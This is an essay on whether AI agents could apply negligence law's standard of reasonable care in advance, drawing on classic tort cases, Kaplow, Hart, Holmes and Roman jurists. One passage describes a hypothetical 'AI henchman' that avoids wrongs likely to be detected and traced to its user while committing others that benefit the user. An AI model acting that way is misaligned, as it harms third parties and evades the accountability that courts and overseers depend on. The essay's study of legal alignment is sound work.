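# Standards of care without courts: can AI agents apply them in advance?

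## What is a standard of care, and who decides whether it was met?

A standard of care is the level of caution the law requires of someone whose conduct may harm others. Drivers owe it to pedestrians, and surgeons owe it to patients. In English-speaking countries the usual wording is "reasonable care". A person who falls short of it and injures somebody is liable for negligence, and a court can make them pay for the damage. Negligence is the most general part of tort law, which also covers civil wrongs such as trespass and defamation.

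Judges and legislators state the standard of reasonable care in general terms, and usually a judge or jury works out what it required in a particular situation only after an accident. Some legal scholars want AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal with limited supervision) to follow the law as they act, including basic tort law. Such an agent would have to apply the standard before any court had looked at the facts.

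### The parts of a negligence claim

To win a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the elements as duty, breach, two kinds of causation, and injury. American negligence law is mostly state law, so the wording varies by state, but the substance is the same.

A cyclist who is hit by a car and sues the driver for negligence must first show that the driver owed her a duty of care. This is rarely hard, because modern courts define the duty broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. One exception is that a passer-by usually has no duty to rescue a stranger. Next, the cyclist must show breach, meaning that the driver took less care than the standard required. She must then show that she would not have been hurt but for the driver's conduct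 (factual cause), and that the link between the conduct and her injury was not too remote or unforeseeable to hold the driver responsible (proximate cause). Finally, there must be an actual injury. Choi notes that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence.

So courts rule on care only when someone has been harmed and has sued. They rarely see careless conduct that causes no harm.

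### The reasonable person

Deciding whether someone breached a duty of care requires a standard, and the classic dispute over which one to use is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 about a haystack. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages Vaughan owned. Badly stacked hay ferments, heats up and can catch fire by itself. Over five weeks, people repeatedly warned Menlove about the stack. He had insurance, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he answered that "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay, which may have increased the danger. The stack caught fire, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then to the cottages, which burned down.

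The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use "such reasonable caution as a prudent man would have exercised", and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should instead have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that if he had, he should not be held responsible for the misfortune of being less clever than other men. They added that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain to serve as a test.

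The court refused. Chief Justice Tindal said that Menlove's own standard would be too uncertain to give a rule, because individual judgment is as variable as "the length of the foot of each individual". He also rejected the objection that the prudent-man test was too hard to apply, saying that juries had always managed it. This answer relies on experience and leaves prudence undefined. A modern version of Menlove's complaint is that such standards have no usable content until a court has ruled.

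Tindal took the test from older law on borrowed and entrusted goods, including an example about a borrowed horse and a stable door left open, and the judges did not think they were inventing anything. Menlove was also an easy defendant to find against. One judge took his "chance it" remark as a sign that he had his insurance in mind, and another said the only reason to alter the verdict would be to increase the damages. Still, the principle covers harder cases than his, because a defendant's honest best judgment is no defence if a prudent person would have done better.

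Lawyers now measure conduct against that of the reasonable person, an imagined careful person. They call the test objective because it does not depend on what the defendant thought or intended. According to Choi, a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver are held to the same standard on the road. He also describes a shift in emphasis since the older cases, from how people usually behave to how they should behave. The standard still depends partly on a person's role. Someone who builds AI models might have to match a colleague with the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, while someone who cleans the training data might be compared only with a school or college graduate.

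### Judge and jury

In the United States, a jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant met the standard. In *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, Kelley and Wendt (2002) reviewed pattern instructions, the standard texts that judges read to jurors. They describe the jury as applying breach and proximate cause to the facts, a central role that state constitutions guarantee. The judge decides whether a duty exists and tells the jury what the law is. A torts casebook on the open platform H2O points out that a judge can also decide that a set of facts does not merit a jury's attention, however sympathetic the injured person may be.

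The instructions give jurors little guidance. Wisconsin's, quoted in CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an open torts textbook, begins, "A person is negligent when he fails to exercise ordinary care." Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, found that pattern instructions typically tell jurors to apply the reasonable person standard without explaining or defining it. The jurors, twelve of them, or six in some courts, then rely on their own sense of how a careful person behaves, and they usually return a verdict without giving reasons.

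Many other legal systems decide negligence claims without a jury. In Germany and France, professional judges decide them and give written reasons. England, where a jury decided against Menlove, now tries almost all such claims before a judge alone. Even in the United States, admiralty courts normally hear shipping disputes without a jury, and two of the best-known American opinions on reasonable care come from shipping cases that a judge decided.

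### The Hand formula

One of them is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines badly, and the whole group broke loose. Wind and tide carried the *Anna C* into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the bargee, the man in charge of it, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank.

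The tug's side had plainly been careless. The open question was whether the barge's owner had been careless too, by leaving her unattended, in which case the owner would have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Judge Learned Hand went through about a century of decisions on absent bargees and concluded that they yielded no general rule. He then explained why there could be none. The danger from a loose barge changes with place and time; it grows when a storm threatens or when the harbour is crowded. The owner's duty therefore depends on three quantities, which he put into algebra:

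$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the loss if the harm happens. The owner is liable for not taking a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the loss. Suppose a watchman costs $50 a night and would prevent a sinking that would cost $100,000. Without him, the chance of that sinking is one in a thousand each night. The expected loss is $100 a night, so the owner ought to pay for the watchman.

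Hand himself put no figure on any of the three quantities. He observed that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he decided the case on its circumstances: short January days, heavy wartime traffic, barges constantly shifted in and out, and a bargee whose excuse was made up. The court held only that, in those conditions, it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had some excuse for being away. It left open whether he had to stay aboard at night.

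The Hand formula owes its fame more to scholars than to Hand. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* counts only eleven opinions, written between 1938 and 1949, in which he mentioned the test, and finds none in which he used it to decide negligence. Richard Posner, a law professor and later a judge, revived it as an expression of economic efficiency. Critics of that version include Weil, whose *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* states the test just as Hand did and argues that it fails.

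Jurors seldom hear of the Hand formula. Gilles describes a wide gap between pattern jury instructions, which leave the reasonable person undefined, and appellate opinions, which typically interpret negligence in terms of costs and benefits. The Restatement, an influential summary of American common law, also interprets it that way. According to the H2O casebook, even senior practitioners typically do not know *Carroll Towing*. The formula is best taken as one explanation of what reasonable care is. Whether jurors reach the same answers without it is a separate, empirical question.

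### Custom

Defendants often reply that they did what everyone in their trade does. Hand had dealt with that reply fifteen years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were hauling coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast radio warnings twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, after at least some of their masters received the morning forecast or its equivalent. The masters of the two tugs heard nothing because the only radios aboard were their own private sets, which did not work.

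Only one coastal towing line supplied its tugs with radios, and the court had to decide whether the others were careless not to. Hand accepted that in most cases reasonable prudence is common prudence. But he reasoned that no trade can set its own test, because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a new and available device. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. A radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave warnings a tug could get no other way. The court held the tugs responsible.

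Hand stated a broader principle than the case required. He conceded in the opinion that there was no settled custom on radios in 1928, since some tugs had them and some did not. The ruling was also strictly about seaworthiness, although courts have since cited it in many kinds of negligence cases. Hand still gave custom some weight in the later *Carroll Towing* case, where he allowed that it should perhaps control if bargees in New York Harbor customarily went ashore at night. Today, following custom usually counts as evidence of care but does not prove it. Medicine and law are the main exceptions. Choi explains that because respected practitioners in those professions often disagree, courts hold doctors and lawyers to the profession's established practice, and following a minority school can be enough to meet the standard.

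### Rules, standards and AI agents

A 55 mph speed limit is a rule. It fixes what the law requires before anyone sets out, and a police officer with a radar gun can tell who broke it. A duty to drive at "a reasonable speed" is a standard, and somebody has to judge what it requires from the fog, the traffic and the state of the road. The speed limit will sometimes be wrong for the conditions, since 55 is too fast on black ice and 60 may be harmless on a dry, empty highway. The standard can fit both situations, but the driver and the court may disagree about what speed was reasonable.

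Traffic statutes and the standard of reasonable care apply together. In many states, breaking a traffic statute is itself proof of unreasonable conduct, which lawyers call negligence per se. But obeying the statute does not prove that the conduct was reasonable. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent.

These duties now fall on people and companies. If an AI agent causes harm, the question in a negligence suit is whether its developer or user was careful enough. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law should also place duties on the agent itself, without giving it rights, and should require designers to build it to comply. They define an AI agent more strictly than people usually do, as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. In 2025 they wrote that no such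 system yet existed, and they accept that a looser definition would probably suit legal purposes better.

A law-following AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues define it, serves its user loyally but refuses illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which avoids wrongs that are likely to be detected and traced to its user but commits others when they would benefit the user. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, they leave open that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk, and they think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. But they consider basic tort law, along with central parts of criminal and constitutional law, among the most important areas of law for an agent to follow.

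Much of the earlier scholarship on machines and law assumed that engineers would have to translate a small, fixed set of legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this unnecessary, because current systems can read statutes and cases in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. The range of work these models do gives designers another reason not to rely only on a fixed list of rules. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable, because it is the common law's most general and flexible cause of action and the models are used in almost every kind of work. His argument concerns developers' liability, but the point about breadth also applies to the agents themselves. Designers have good reason to keep some flat prohibitions, which are easier to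 test, but a prohibition covers only what its author foresaw.

Menlove's haystack is a fair example of a risk that someone writing a list of rules might miss. The claim was new when it reached the court, and the judges decided it from a general duty not to use one's own property in a way that injures a neighbour. If an agent had run Menlove's farm from a list of forbidden acts that didn't mention haystacks, it would have had no instruction to take the stack down. Under a duty of reasonable care, it would have had to weigh five weeks of warnings and decide, without a jury, how many were enough.

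## Does "reasonable care" mean anything before a court has ruled?

A sceptic would say that the agent on Menlove's farm has an impossible job, because there was no answer to how many warnings were enough until the jury gave one. On this view, "reasonable care" means only that other people will decide later. Someone who consults the law before acting finds the same few undefined words that the jurors will hear. An agent ordered to comply has to decide for itself what those words require, so it relies on its own best judgment, which the court would not accept from Menlove.

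This is a strong objection, but it runs together four claims that are worth separating:

- The content claim is that before the verdict there is no requirement to take any particular precaution. The verdict creates the requirement.
- The knowledge claim is weaker. Perhaps there was a requirement all along, but nobody can find out what it is until the verdict.
- The authority claim is that only an accountable body, such as a court, may settle how much risk some people can impose on others. Someone who worked out the right answer privately would still have no standing to settle it.
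- The development claim is that the standard improves only through a run of decided cases, in which courts learn from accidents that nobody had thought about.

Answering one of these claims may not answer the others. A machine that predicted verdicts perfectly would answer the knowledge claim but not the authority claim. If the content claim is true, neither prediction nor good intentions would help, because an agent that tried to comply in advance would be inventing the requirement. So the content claim is the one to test first. The authority and development claims depend more on what courts do for a society than on what the words mean.

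### When does the law get its content?

Economics offers some support for the content claim. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. A 55 mph limit and a ban on unreasonable speed could lead to the same judgment of the same driver, but under the limit, an official has decided how fast is too fast before anyone drives.

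Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how simple the law is. A rule could set forty speed limits for different roads and weather, and a court could apply a standard very crudely. Much of the common complaint that rules forbid harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is therefore about the simplicity of those rules.

The timing affects who pays. A rule usually costs more to make, because somebody has to study the problem beforehand. A standard usually costs more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the court that judges the act later. Lawmakers bear the cost of making a rule once, and the costs of using a standard come up again with every decision, so the frequency of the conduct determines which form is cheaper. In a simplified version of the argument, a rule is the cheaper choice when

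$$R - S < N \times (a + q \times c)$$

Here *R* and *S* are the costs of making the rule and the standard, and *N* is the number of times people face the decision. The extra cost to each person of interpreting the standard is *a*, the share of decisions that reach a court is *q*, and the extra cost of judging one of them under a standard is *c*. In an invented example, the rule costs $1 million more to draw up, but the standard costs each person an extra $20 to interpret. One decision in a hundred reaches a court, where judging it under the standard costs an extra $5,000. The standard then costs an average of $70 more per decision, so the rule becomes cheaper overall after about 14,300 decisions. Drivers choosing a speed reach that number very quickly. Farmers stacking hay beside a neighbour's cottage may never reach it, which is one reason to leave haystacks to a general standard.

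Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires of them. A standard that is hard to interpret may therefore guide people badly even if it was easy to create.

AI agents would change both *a* and *N*, with opposing effects. An agent that interprets a standard for a fraction of a cent makes *a* very small, which favours standards. But thousands of copies of the same agent may face the same decision millions of times, which makes *N* very large and favours working out the answer once, in advance.

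Kaplow can be read as allowing that a standard has meaning before a court applies it. He writes that standards are "given content only after individuals act", which suggests otherwise, but he also describes people paying to interpret a standard while they decide what to do. They would be wasting their money if there were nothing to interpret. The two statements are consistent if "content" means official specification and people are paying for an estimate of what that specification will be. On this reading, his model is about when officials specify the standard, and it does not commit him to the view that an act is neither careful nor careless until they do.

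### Hart and Holmes on open standards

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that law would be impossible if people could not interpret general standards for themselves. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that a large society cannot give each person separate orders, so it has to rely on standards that huge numbers of people can understand and apply "without further direction". This works because people can mostly recognise the acts and situations that a general word covers.

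AI agents cannot always apply a standard of care in advance. Hart used "open texture" to describe how general words have clear cases and doubtful ones at the edge. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Brian Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), emphasises that Hart considered open texture an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in situations its drafters did not or could not foresee.

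Lawmakers leave the standard of due care open on purpose. Hart explained that they cannot list the acts that care requires, because situations vary too much, but that the law can rely on common judgments of what is reasonable, because those situations are made up of familiar features of ordinary life. Individuals weigh the harm against the burden of avoiding it, and a court may correct them. Stopping to look before crossing a road is almost no burden to a driver, unless he is carrying a man who is bleeding to death. Hart granted the sceptic's best point, which is that people have to conform to this standard before any official has defined it, and may learn which acts it required only after breaking it, but he did not conclude that they had no standard to conform to.

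Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, had hoped for more specific standards. In lectures published in 1881, he argued that any legal standard must in theory be knowable, because a court that makes a man pay damages assumes he knew the law he broke. He called the care of a prudent man a "featureless generality" and thought it should continually give way to specific rules requiring particular precautions in particular circumstances. If courts left every case to the jury, he argued, they would be admitting that they could not state a large part of the law they expected people to know.

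Holmes thought judges should eventually take over from juries the question of what care requires. When a new kind of accident comes to trial, the judge often lacks the practical experience to answer that question, so he asks a jury, whose members have it. If much the same facts keep coming back, the juries may agree with each other, and the judge can then state their answer as law. If they keep disagreeing, he will see that he has to decide for himself. In Holmes's view, the jury's power to set the standard was lent by judges, who could take it back whenever they felt competent to set it themselves.

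One of Holmes's examples is a law of King Alfred's about people who impaled themselves on a spear that someone else was carrying. The carrier was liable if the point was three fingers higher than the butt, but not if the two were level. Another is a Victorian case in which the plaintiff slipped on a railway company's stairs, where the brass edging had worn smooth. A builder testified that the stairs were unsafe, and the jury found for the plaintiff. The judges set the verdict aside because great numbers of people had used the stairs without an accident. Formally, they held that there was no evidence of negligence, but Holmes said they had in substance ruled that a railway with stairs like those had done all it had to do.

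Holmes did allow an exception for fields where the standard was changing rapidly, and gave some questions of medical treatment as an example. The work of AI agents looks like an obvious candidate for the same exception.

### Two railway crossings

Holmes got the chance to apply his programme forty-six years later, when he wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Baltimore & Ohio R.R. v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman was driving a truck over a level crossing when a train killed him. His widow sued the railway, which replied that Goodman's own carelessness had caused his death. Contributory negligence, as lawyers call this, normally defeated a claim altogether at that time, so the case depended on what care Goodman should have taken.

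Goodman had slowed from ten or twelve miles an hour to five or six as he drove up to the track. His widow argued that a railway building 243 feet up the line blocked any practical view beyond it until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. The train was doing at least sixty, fast enough to cover 243 feet in under three seconds. The jury found for the widow and the court of appeals affirmed, but the Supreme Court reversed. Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near "must stop and get out of his vehicle", though he added that stopping and looking would usually be enough. He accepted that due care is generally a question for the jury, but said that where the standard of conduct is clear, it should be "laid down once for all by the Courts".

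It lasted about seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, went to a crossing to load his truck. Too many trucks were ahead of him at the first depot, so he set off across the tracks to another. He stopped and looked north, but a string of boxcars on the nearest track hid the main line. He listened and heard no bell or whistle. He drove on, still listening, and a passenger train hit him. The legal website Justia's page on *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934) gives the train's speed as an unlawful 25 or 30 miles an hour.

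The trial judge took the case away from the jury and found for the railway because Pokora had not got out to look, and the court of appeals upheld him, relying on *Goodman*. The Supreme Court reversed in Pokora's favour. In the Court's opinion, Justice Benjamin Cardozo went through what would have happened if Pokora had obeyed the rule. Only about eight feet separated the boxcars' track from the main line, and both the boxcars and the locomotive stuck out over the rails. By the time Pokora's seat was clear of the boxcars, the front of his truck might already have been in the train's path. To see anything sooner, he would have had to leave the truck and walk forward. If he left it on the first track, a locomotive might push the boxcars into it. If he left it at the kerb, whatever he saw would be out of date when he returned, because a train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile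 in thirty seconds. He might have been safer driving on while looking and listening.

Getting out was therefore an uncommon precaution, often useless and sometimes dangerous. Cardozo concluded that courts should be cautious about turning standards of behaviour into rules of law, especially when they have no experience to draw on. A judge may take the question of negligence from the jury only when the negligence is so obvious that rational and candid people could not think otherwise. Cardozo accepted the result in *Goodman* because Goodman had eighteen clear feet in which to see the train but failed to look. The remark about getting out was unnecessary and had confused the lower federal courts, so the Supreme Court limited it.

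The two cases are usually taught as a defeat for Holmes, and they do count against writing down exact precautions for unusual situations. A driver who followed *Goodman* exactly at Pokora's crossing would have been obeying the Supreme Court and possibly making himself less safe. An agent given the same instruction would have the same problem.

But *Goodman* was a poor test of what Holmes had proposed in 1881. He had wanted judges to learn from a long series of verdicts, but in 1927 he announced a precaution that few drivers ever took, based on one accident and against the verdict of the jury that had heard the case. Some rules of care at crossings were settled law by then. Cardozo took it for granted that a driver must look along the track if looking would do any good. Most state courts required drivers to look and listen, and whether they also had to stop depended on the circumstances. Pennsylvania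 and a few others required them to stop every time. An Illinois statute required trains to sound a bell or whistle for the last eighty rods (a quarter of a mile) before a crossing, and Cardozo held that a reasonable traveller could take this into account. So by 1934 a driver could know a fair amount about what care required at a crossing without waiting for a verdict, but he could not look up whether to go forward when the boxcars blocked his view.

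Cardozo's reasoning is also some evidence against the sceptic. Although no jury had decided whether Pokora was careful, Cardozo could show that one proposed precaution was a bad idea by asking what it would achieve and what new danger it would create. A thoughtful driver could have asked the same questions at the kerb.

### Can a verdict create a duty that someone has already broken?

A jury in a negligence case decides whether the defendant took less care than the standard required at the time of the accident. A finding that the defendant did so can be true only if the requirement already existed. If the verdict created the requirement, the defendant had nothing to breach, and every finding of negligence would be false, including the one against Menlove for the fire that burned the cottages.

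Someone who holds the content claim can reply that a jury may make up the duty and backdate it. This is coherent, since legislatures sometimes pass retroactive laws. But then no answer the jurors gave could be wrong, so it is hard to see what they are deliberating about. It is also unclear what the judges were doing when they threw out the verdict about the stairs, because they must have been comparing it with something.

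A court's decision can be final without the requirement being whatever the court says it is. Hart made this point in the same chapter, and it answers a sceptic who might give up on juries and look to the last court instead. In a game with an official scorer, the scorer's decision is final, but the scorer is trying to apply the same scoring rule as the players. They keep count by that rule before the scorer announces anything, and they mostly agree. If the scorer could award points at whim, it would be a different game. Similarly, Holmes had the final word on Goodman's accident, but his own court could still treat part of what he said as a mistake.

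Waiting for a court would also give agents little guidance, because a jury's verdict binds only the two parties and comes without reasons. Even if a jury had gone on to find that Pokora was careful, the next ice dealer at that crossing would have had no official ruling on what to do. If a standard had no content until a verdict supplied it, almost no one would ever have a standard to follow, yet people have been driving with reasonable care for a century.

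So the content claim is false in general, but a narrower version is much harder to dismiss. Cardozo held only that a jury could reasonably find Pokora either careful or careless. If two juries heard identical evidence, and one found for Pokora and the other for the railway, neither would have made an error that a higher court would correct. Before the verdict, the law allowed both answers, and the verdict settled the matter between the parties by choosing one.

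Philosophers of law disagree about such cases. Hart held that at the doubtful edge of a rule a judge has discretion and makes new law by using it. Ronald Dworkin held that legal principles bind judges even there, so one side is entitled to win, however hard it may be to tell which. The legal philosopher Roger Shiner argues that the language and metaphors in Hart's account of common-law rule-making left him open to Dworkin's critique. The narrow content claim is true if Hart was right, but if Dworkin was right even that claim fails, and what remains is a problem of knowledge. The difference is small for an agent that has to act now, since on either view it will meet some cases in which it cannot point to a settled answer.

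How many such cases an agent will meet matters far more, and it can't be deduced by logic. Court records are a misleading guide because, as Holmes observed, the cases that people fight a long way through the courts tend to be the doubtful ones. Nobody litigates the thousands of times a driver looked, saw a train and waited at the crossing. Holmes also thought that most negligence cases went to juries because the parties disputed what the defendant had done, with little doubt about the standard. If a brick falls from a railway bridge onto a passer-by, the hard part is finding out whether the company let the bridge fall into disrepair. An agent deciding whether to repair a bridge doesn't have that problem, although it has to estimate dangers that a jury will later know came true.

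### Who has raised the objection against AI agents?

Writers on AI have more often raised a related objection, that machines cannot cope with open-ended legal language. O'Keefe and colleagues collect several examples, which they dispute. Mark Chinen wrote that law cannot always be reduced to a set of decision rules. Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero saw a conflict between the inflexibility of code and the openness of law to interpretation. Simon Chesterman noted that computers might have difficulty parsing the natural language of legal rules. Ashley Deeks, writing about autonomous weapons, thought that programmers would have to encode all the applicable laws of war beforehand, because no human would be there to intervene between the machine's decision and its execution.

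Current models can read statutes and cases directly, which is a convincing answer to a complaint about parsing. It is a much weaker answer to the narrow content claim, because a model could read and understand every crossing case ever decided and correctly conclude that Pokora's question was one for the jury. Deeks comes closest to the sceptic's concern about timing, but in the passages that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, none of the four claims that a legal standard has no content until someone adjudicates it.

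Supporters of the idea have come closer to raising the full objection. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) criticizes earlier writers for treating law as an umpire that calls fouls on AI systems. He wants it to be a coach as well, so that models can learn how to behave from statutes and decided cases. He lists incompleteness as a likely objection to this plan. Coaching suits the parts of reasonable care that past cases have worked out, such as looking down the track when there is a view. It helps less at a crossing like Pokora's, where a model could learn from the opinion, at most, which considerations to weigh.

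In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) also concede that law will sometimes be an incomplete guide to action. For those situations they suggest borrowing lawyers' methods, including reasoning by analogy from the facts of earlier cases, though they think current systems cannot yet make the complex value judgments this requires. One of their examples of a legally aligned system is a medical diagnosis tool that complies with the appropriate standards of care. Medicine is one of the easier places to begin because courts hold doctors to the established practice of their profession, which a model can study before a court has ruled.

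## How do people follow such standards when no court will rule?

Doctors decide what careful treatment is without waiting for a judge to tell them. Companies, armies and governments also act under open-ended legal standards every day, and very little of what they do reaches a court. They rely on legal advisers, who review their plans and tell them whether those plans would meet the standard.

This counts against the sceptic, because it suggests that people can learn much of what a standard requires without a verdict. But the adviser might be careful only because a court could review the matter later. If so, the possibility of review improves the advice even when no court hears the case, and the advice would get worse without it. How much worse depends on what else keeps the adviser honest.

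### Private lawyers

*Legal Advice* (Shavell 1998) defines legal advice as the information lawyers give clients about legal rules, the likelihood and size of the sanctions for breaking them, and litigation. It distinguishes advice that people get while considering an act from advice they get afterwards. *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed* (Kaplow and Shavell 1990) points out that people often ask for advice only after an accident, when it can no longer prevent the accident. Advice given then can still affect conduct indirectly. *Legal Advice about Information to Present in Litigation* (Kaplow and Shavell 1989) observes that a lawyer who helps choose what to tell a tribunal tends to get the client a better result, so people who expect that help may act differently from the start.

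A firm that takes legal advice before acting still makes the decision. Its lawyer works from statutes, decided cases, a sense of what similar claims settle for, and whatever facts the firm supplies. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. Ordinary carelessness is usually neither, so that rule doesn't stop a lawyer from explaining that paying for an occasional accident would be cheaper than preventing it.

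Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, asked whether people want more legal advice about future acts than is worth paying for from society's point of view. They found that demand for correct advice is about right under strict liability, where an injurer pays for the harm he causes however careful he was, but too high under negligence.

Suppose, for example, that a firm stores fuel near some houses and could put up a barrier for $45,000. At half of all such sites, the barrier would cut the expected harm to the neighbours from $100,000 to $40,000, so reasonable care requires it. At the other half, it would cut the harm only to $70,000, so reasonable care doesn't require it. The firm can't tell which kind of site it has, but an adviser can.

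Without advice, the firm will put up the barrier, because going without one means an even chance of being liable for $100,000. With advice, it spends $45,000 at the half of sites that need a barrier and nothing at the others, which saves it $22,500 on average. But each time the firm leaves out the barrier, its neighbours face another $30,000 of expected harm, and nobody compensates them. Counting the neighbours' harm as well, the advice saves $15,000 at half the sites, or $7,500 on average. If the adviser charges $15,000, the firm will pay, and society will be $7,500 worse off. Under strict liability, the firm would also have to pay for the neighbours' extra harm, so the advice would be worth only $7,500 to it and it would not buy it.

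That adviser at least describes the law correctly. Lawyers also learn where courts go wrong. If juries in some county never notice a particular danger, a lawyer can tell clients not to guard against it. Kaplow and Shavell found that people want too much of this advice under both liability rules. They want too much because the advice saves them money without reducing the danger. A lawyer could predict the court perfectly in such a case and still give no useful guidance about care.

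A private lawyer's mistakes seldom come to light, because someone has to suffer harm and sue, and most claims settle before a court rules. Conversations between lawyer and client are also normally confidential. *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (Shavell, 1988) examines the benefits and drawbacks of that protection. Overcautious advice is even harder to detect, because a client who builds an unnecessary barrier has no accident to prompt a complaint.

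### Roman jurists

The Romans developed much of their law of negligence through advisers who had no power to decide cases. The Lex Aquilia, a statute historians usually date to about 287 BC, made people pay for unlawfully killing another person's slave or livestock, and for burning, breaking or injuring other property. It treated enslaved people as property, and many of the surviving cases are about what an owner could recover when one was killed or injured.

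The statute required that the damage be unlawful (*iniuria*), which left much to interpretation. By the early third century AD, the jurist Ulpian took unlawful damage to include damage that someone caused through negligence (*culpa*) without intending any wrong. Paschalidis's *What did iniuria in the lex Aquilia actually mean?* describes a long scholarly debate about how *iniuria* and *culpa* were related. Several ancient texts seem to show the meaning of *iniuria* changing over the centuries.

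Roman jurists were legal experts, mostly well-off men who charged no fee. A magistrate decided whether to allow a claim, and a private citizen acted as judge for that one case. The magistrate, the judge and the parties could all ask a jurist for an opinion. These opinions survive mainly in the Digest, the collection of extracts that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. Scott (1932) translated them into English in *The Digest or Pandects*. Scholars have often criticised the translation, but it is good enough for following the arguments.

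Many opinions began with an accident. After two wagons rolled back on the Capitoline Hill and crushed a slave boy, the boy's owner asked the jurist Alfenus whom to sue. Alfenus told him it depended on the cause. If the drivers had chosen to let go of the wagon, they were liable. If the mules had taken fright and the drivers had let go to save themselves, the mules' owner was liable. If the mules had slipped under a load that nobody could hold, neither the drivers nor the mules' owner was liable. Because the answer covered several possible causes, the next driver on that hill could in principle have used it before an accident happened.

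Jurists also discussed example cases that no client had brought. In one (Digest 9.2.31), a man pruning a tree drops a branch and kills somebody passing underneath. The jurist Paul begins with a fairly rigid rule that the pruner is liable only if he dropped it in a public place and gave no warning. He then reports that Quintus Mucius, who had died about three hundred years earlier, thought the pruner could be liable on private land too. Mucius considered it negligent to omit a precaution that a diligent man would have taken, or to shout only when it is too late to get out of the way.

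If that is the reason for liability, who owns the land matters much less, because people often cross private land. Liability depends mainly on whether the pruner could expect anybody to be there. Where there is no path, he is liable only if he drops the branch on someone deliberately, since he could not have guessed that anyone would come by.

Mucius's diligent man clearly resembles the reasonable person, and the passage contains no verdict. A pruner who knew the argument could work out before climbing the tree that he should look for a path and shout early, but he still wouldn't know how faint a path has to be before he can ignore it. Historians are cautious about crediting every word to Mucius, because Justinian's compilers had permission to alter what they copied.

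The case of the barber (Digest 9.2.11) is less clear. Some people are playing ball near a barber who is shaving a slave. One of them hits the ball too hard, and it strikes the barber's hand, so that the razor cuts the slave's throat. The jurist Mela said that whoever was negligent is liable, which mostly leaves open who was negligent. Proculus blamed the barber. Ulpian partly agreed, if the barber regularly shaved people where others usually played or where traffic was heavy. But he added that one could also fairly blame a person who sits down in a barber's chair in a dangerous place.

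Ulpian says no more about the case. A barber reading the passage would easily see that he should put his chair somewhere else. A sceptic could still cite it as evidence that experts cannot settle a hard case without a court, and that seems right about who pays. But people can be unsure how a court would divide the blame and still be fairly sure what a careful person would do.

The Digest also contains guidance that Menlove could have used. Paul considered a farmer who burns stubble and sets fire to a neighbour's wheat or vines. The farmer is negligent if he lit the fire on a windy day or did nothing to stop it spreading, but not if he took every precaution or if a sudden violent gust carried the fire across.

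At first a jurist's opinion did not bind judges and had only his reputation behind it. From Augustus onwards, emperors licensed some jurists to give opinions on the emperor's authority, and the second-century jurist Gaius wrote that a judge had to follow those opinions when they all agreed. A law of 426 required judges to follow the majority of five named jurists, including Papinian, whose opinion broke ties.

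Roman jurists found each other's mistakes by arguing over the same examples. Proculus held that nobody could sue a neighbour for keeping an oven against a shared wall, just as nobody could sue a neighbour for having a hearth. Ulpian thought it fairer to allow a claim if the wall actually burned. If nothing had burned yet but the neighbour was worried, he thought it would be enough for the oven's owner to give a bond against the threatened damage. Arguing this way is good for catching inconsistency, but the jurists couldn't learn from it whether their advice prevented accidents. It is also unclear how many of the people whose conduct they discussed, such as barbers, had heard of the advice.

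### Military legal advisers

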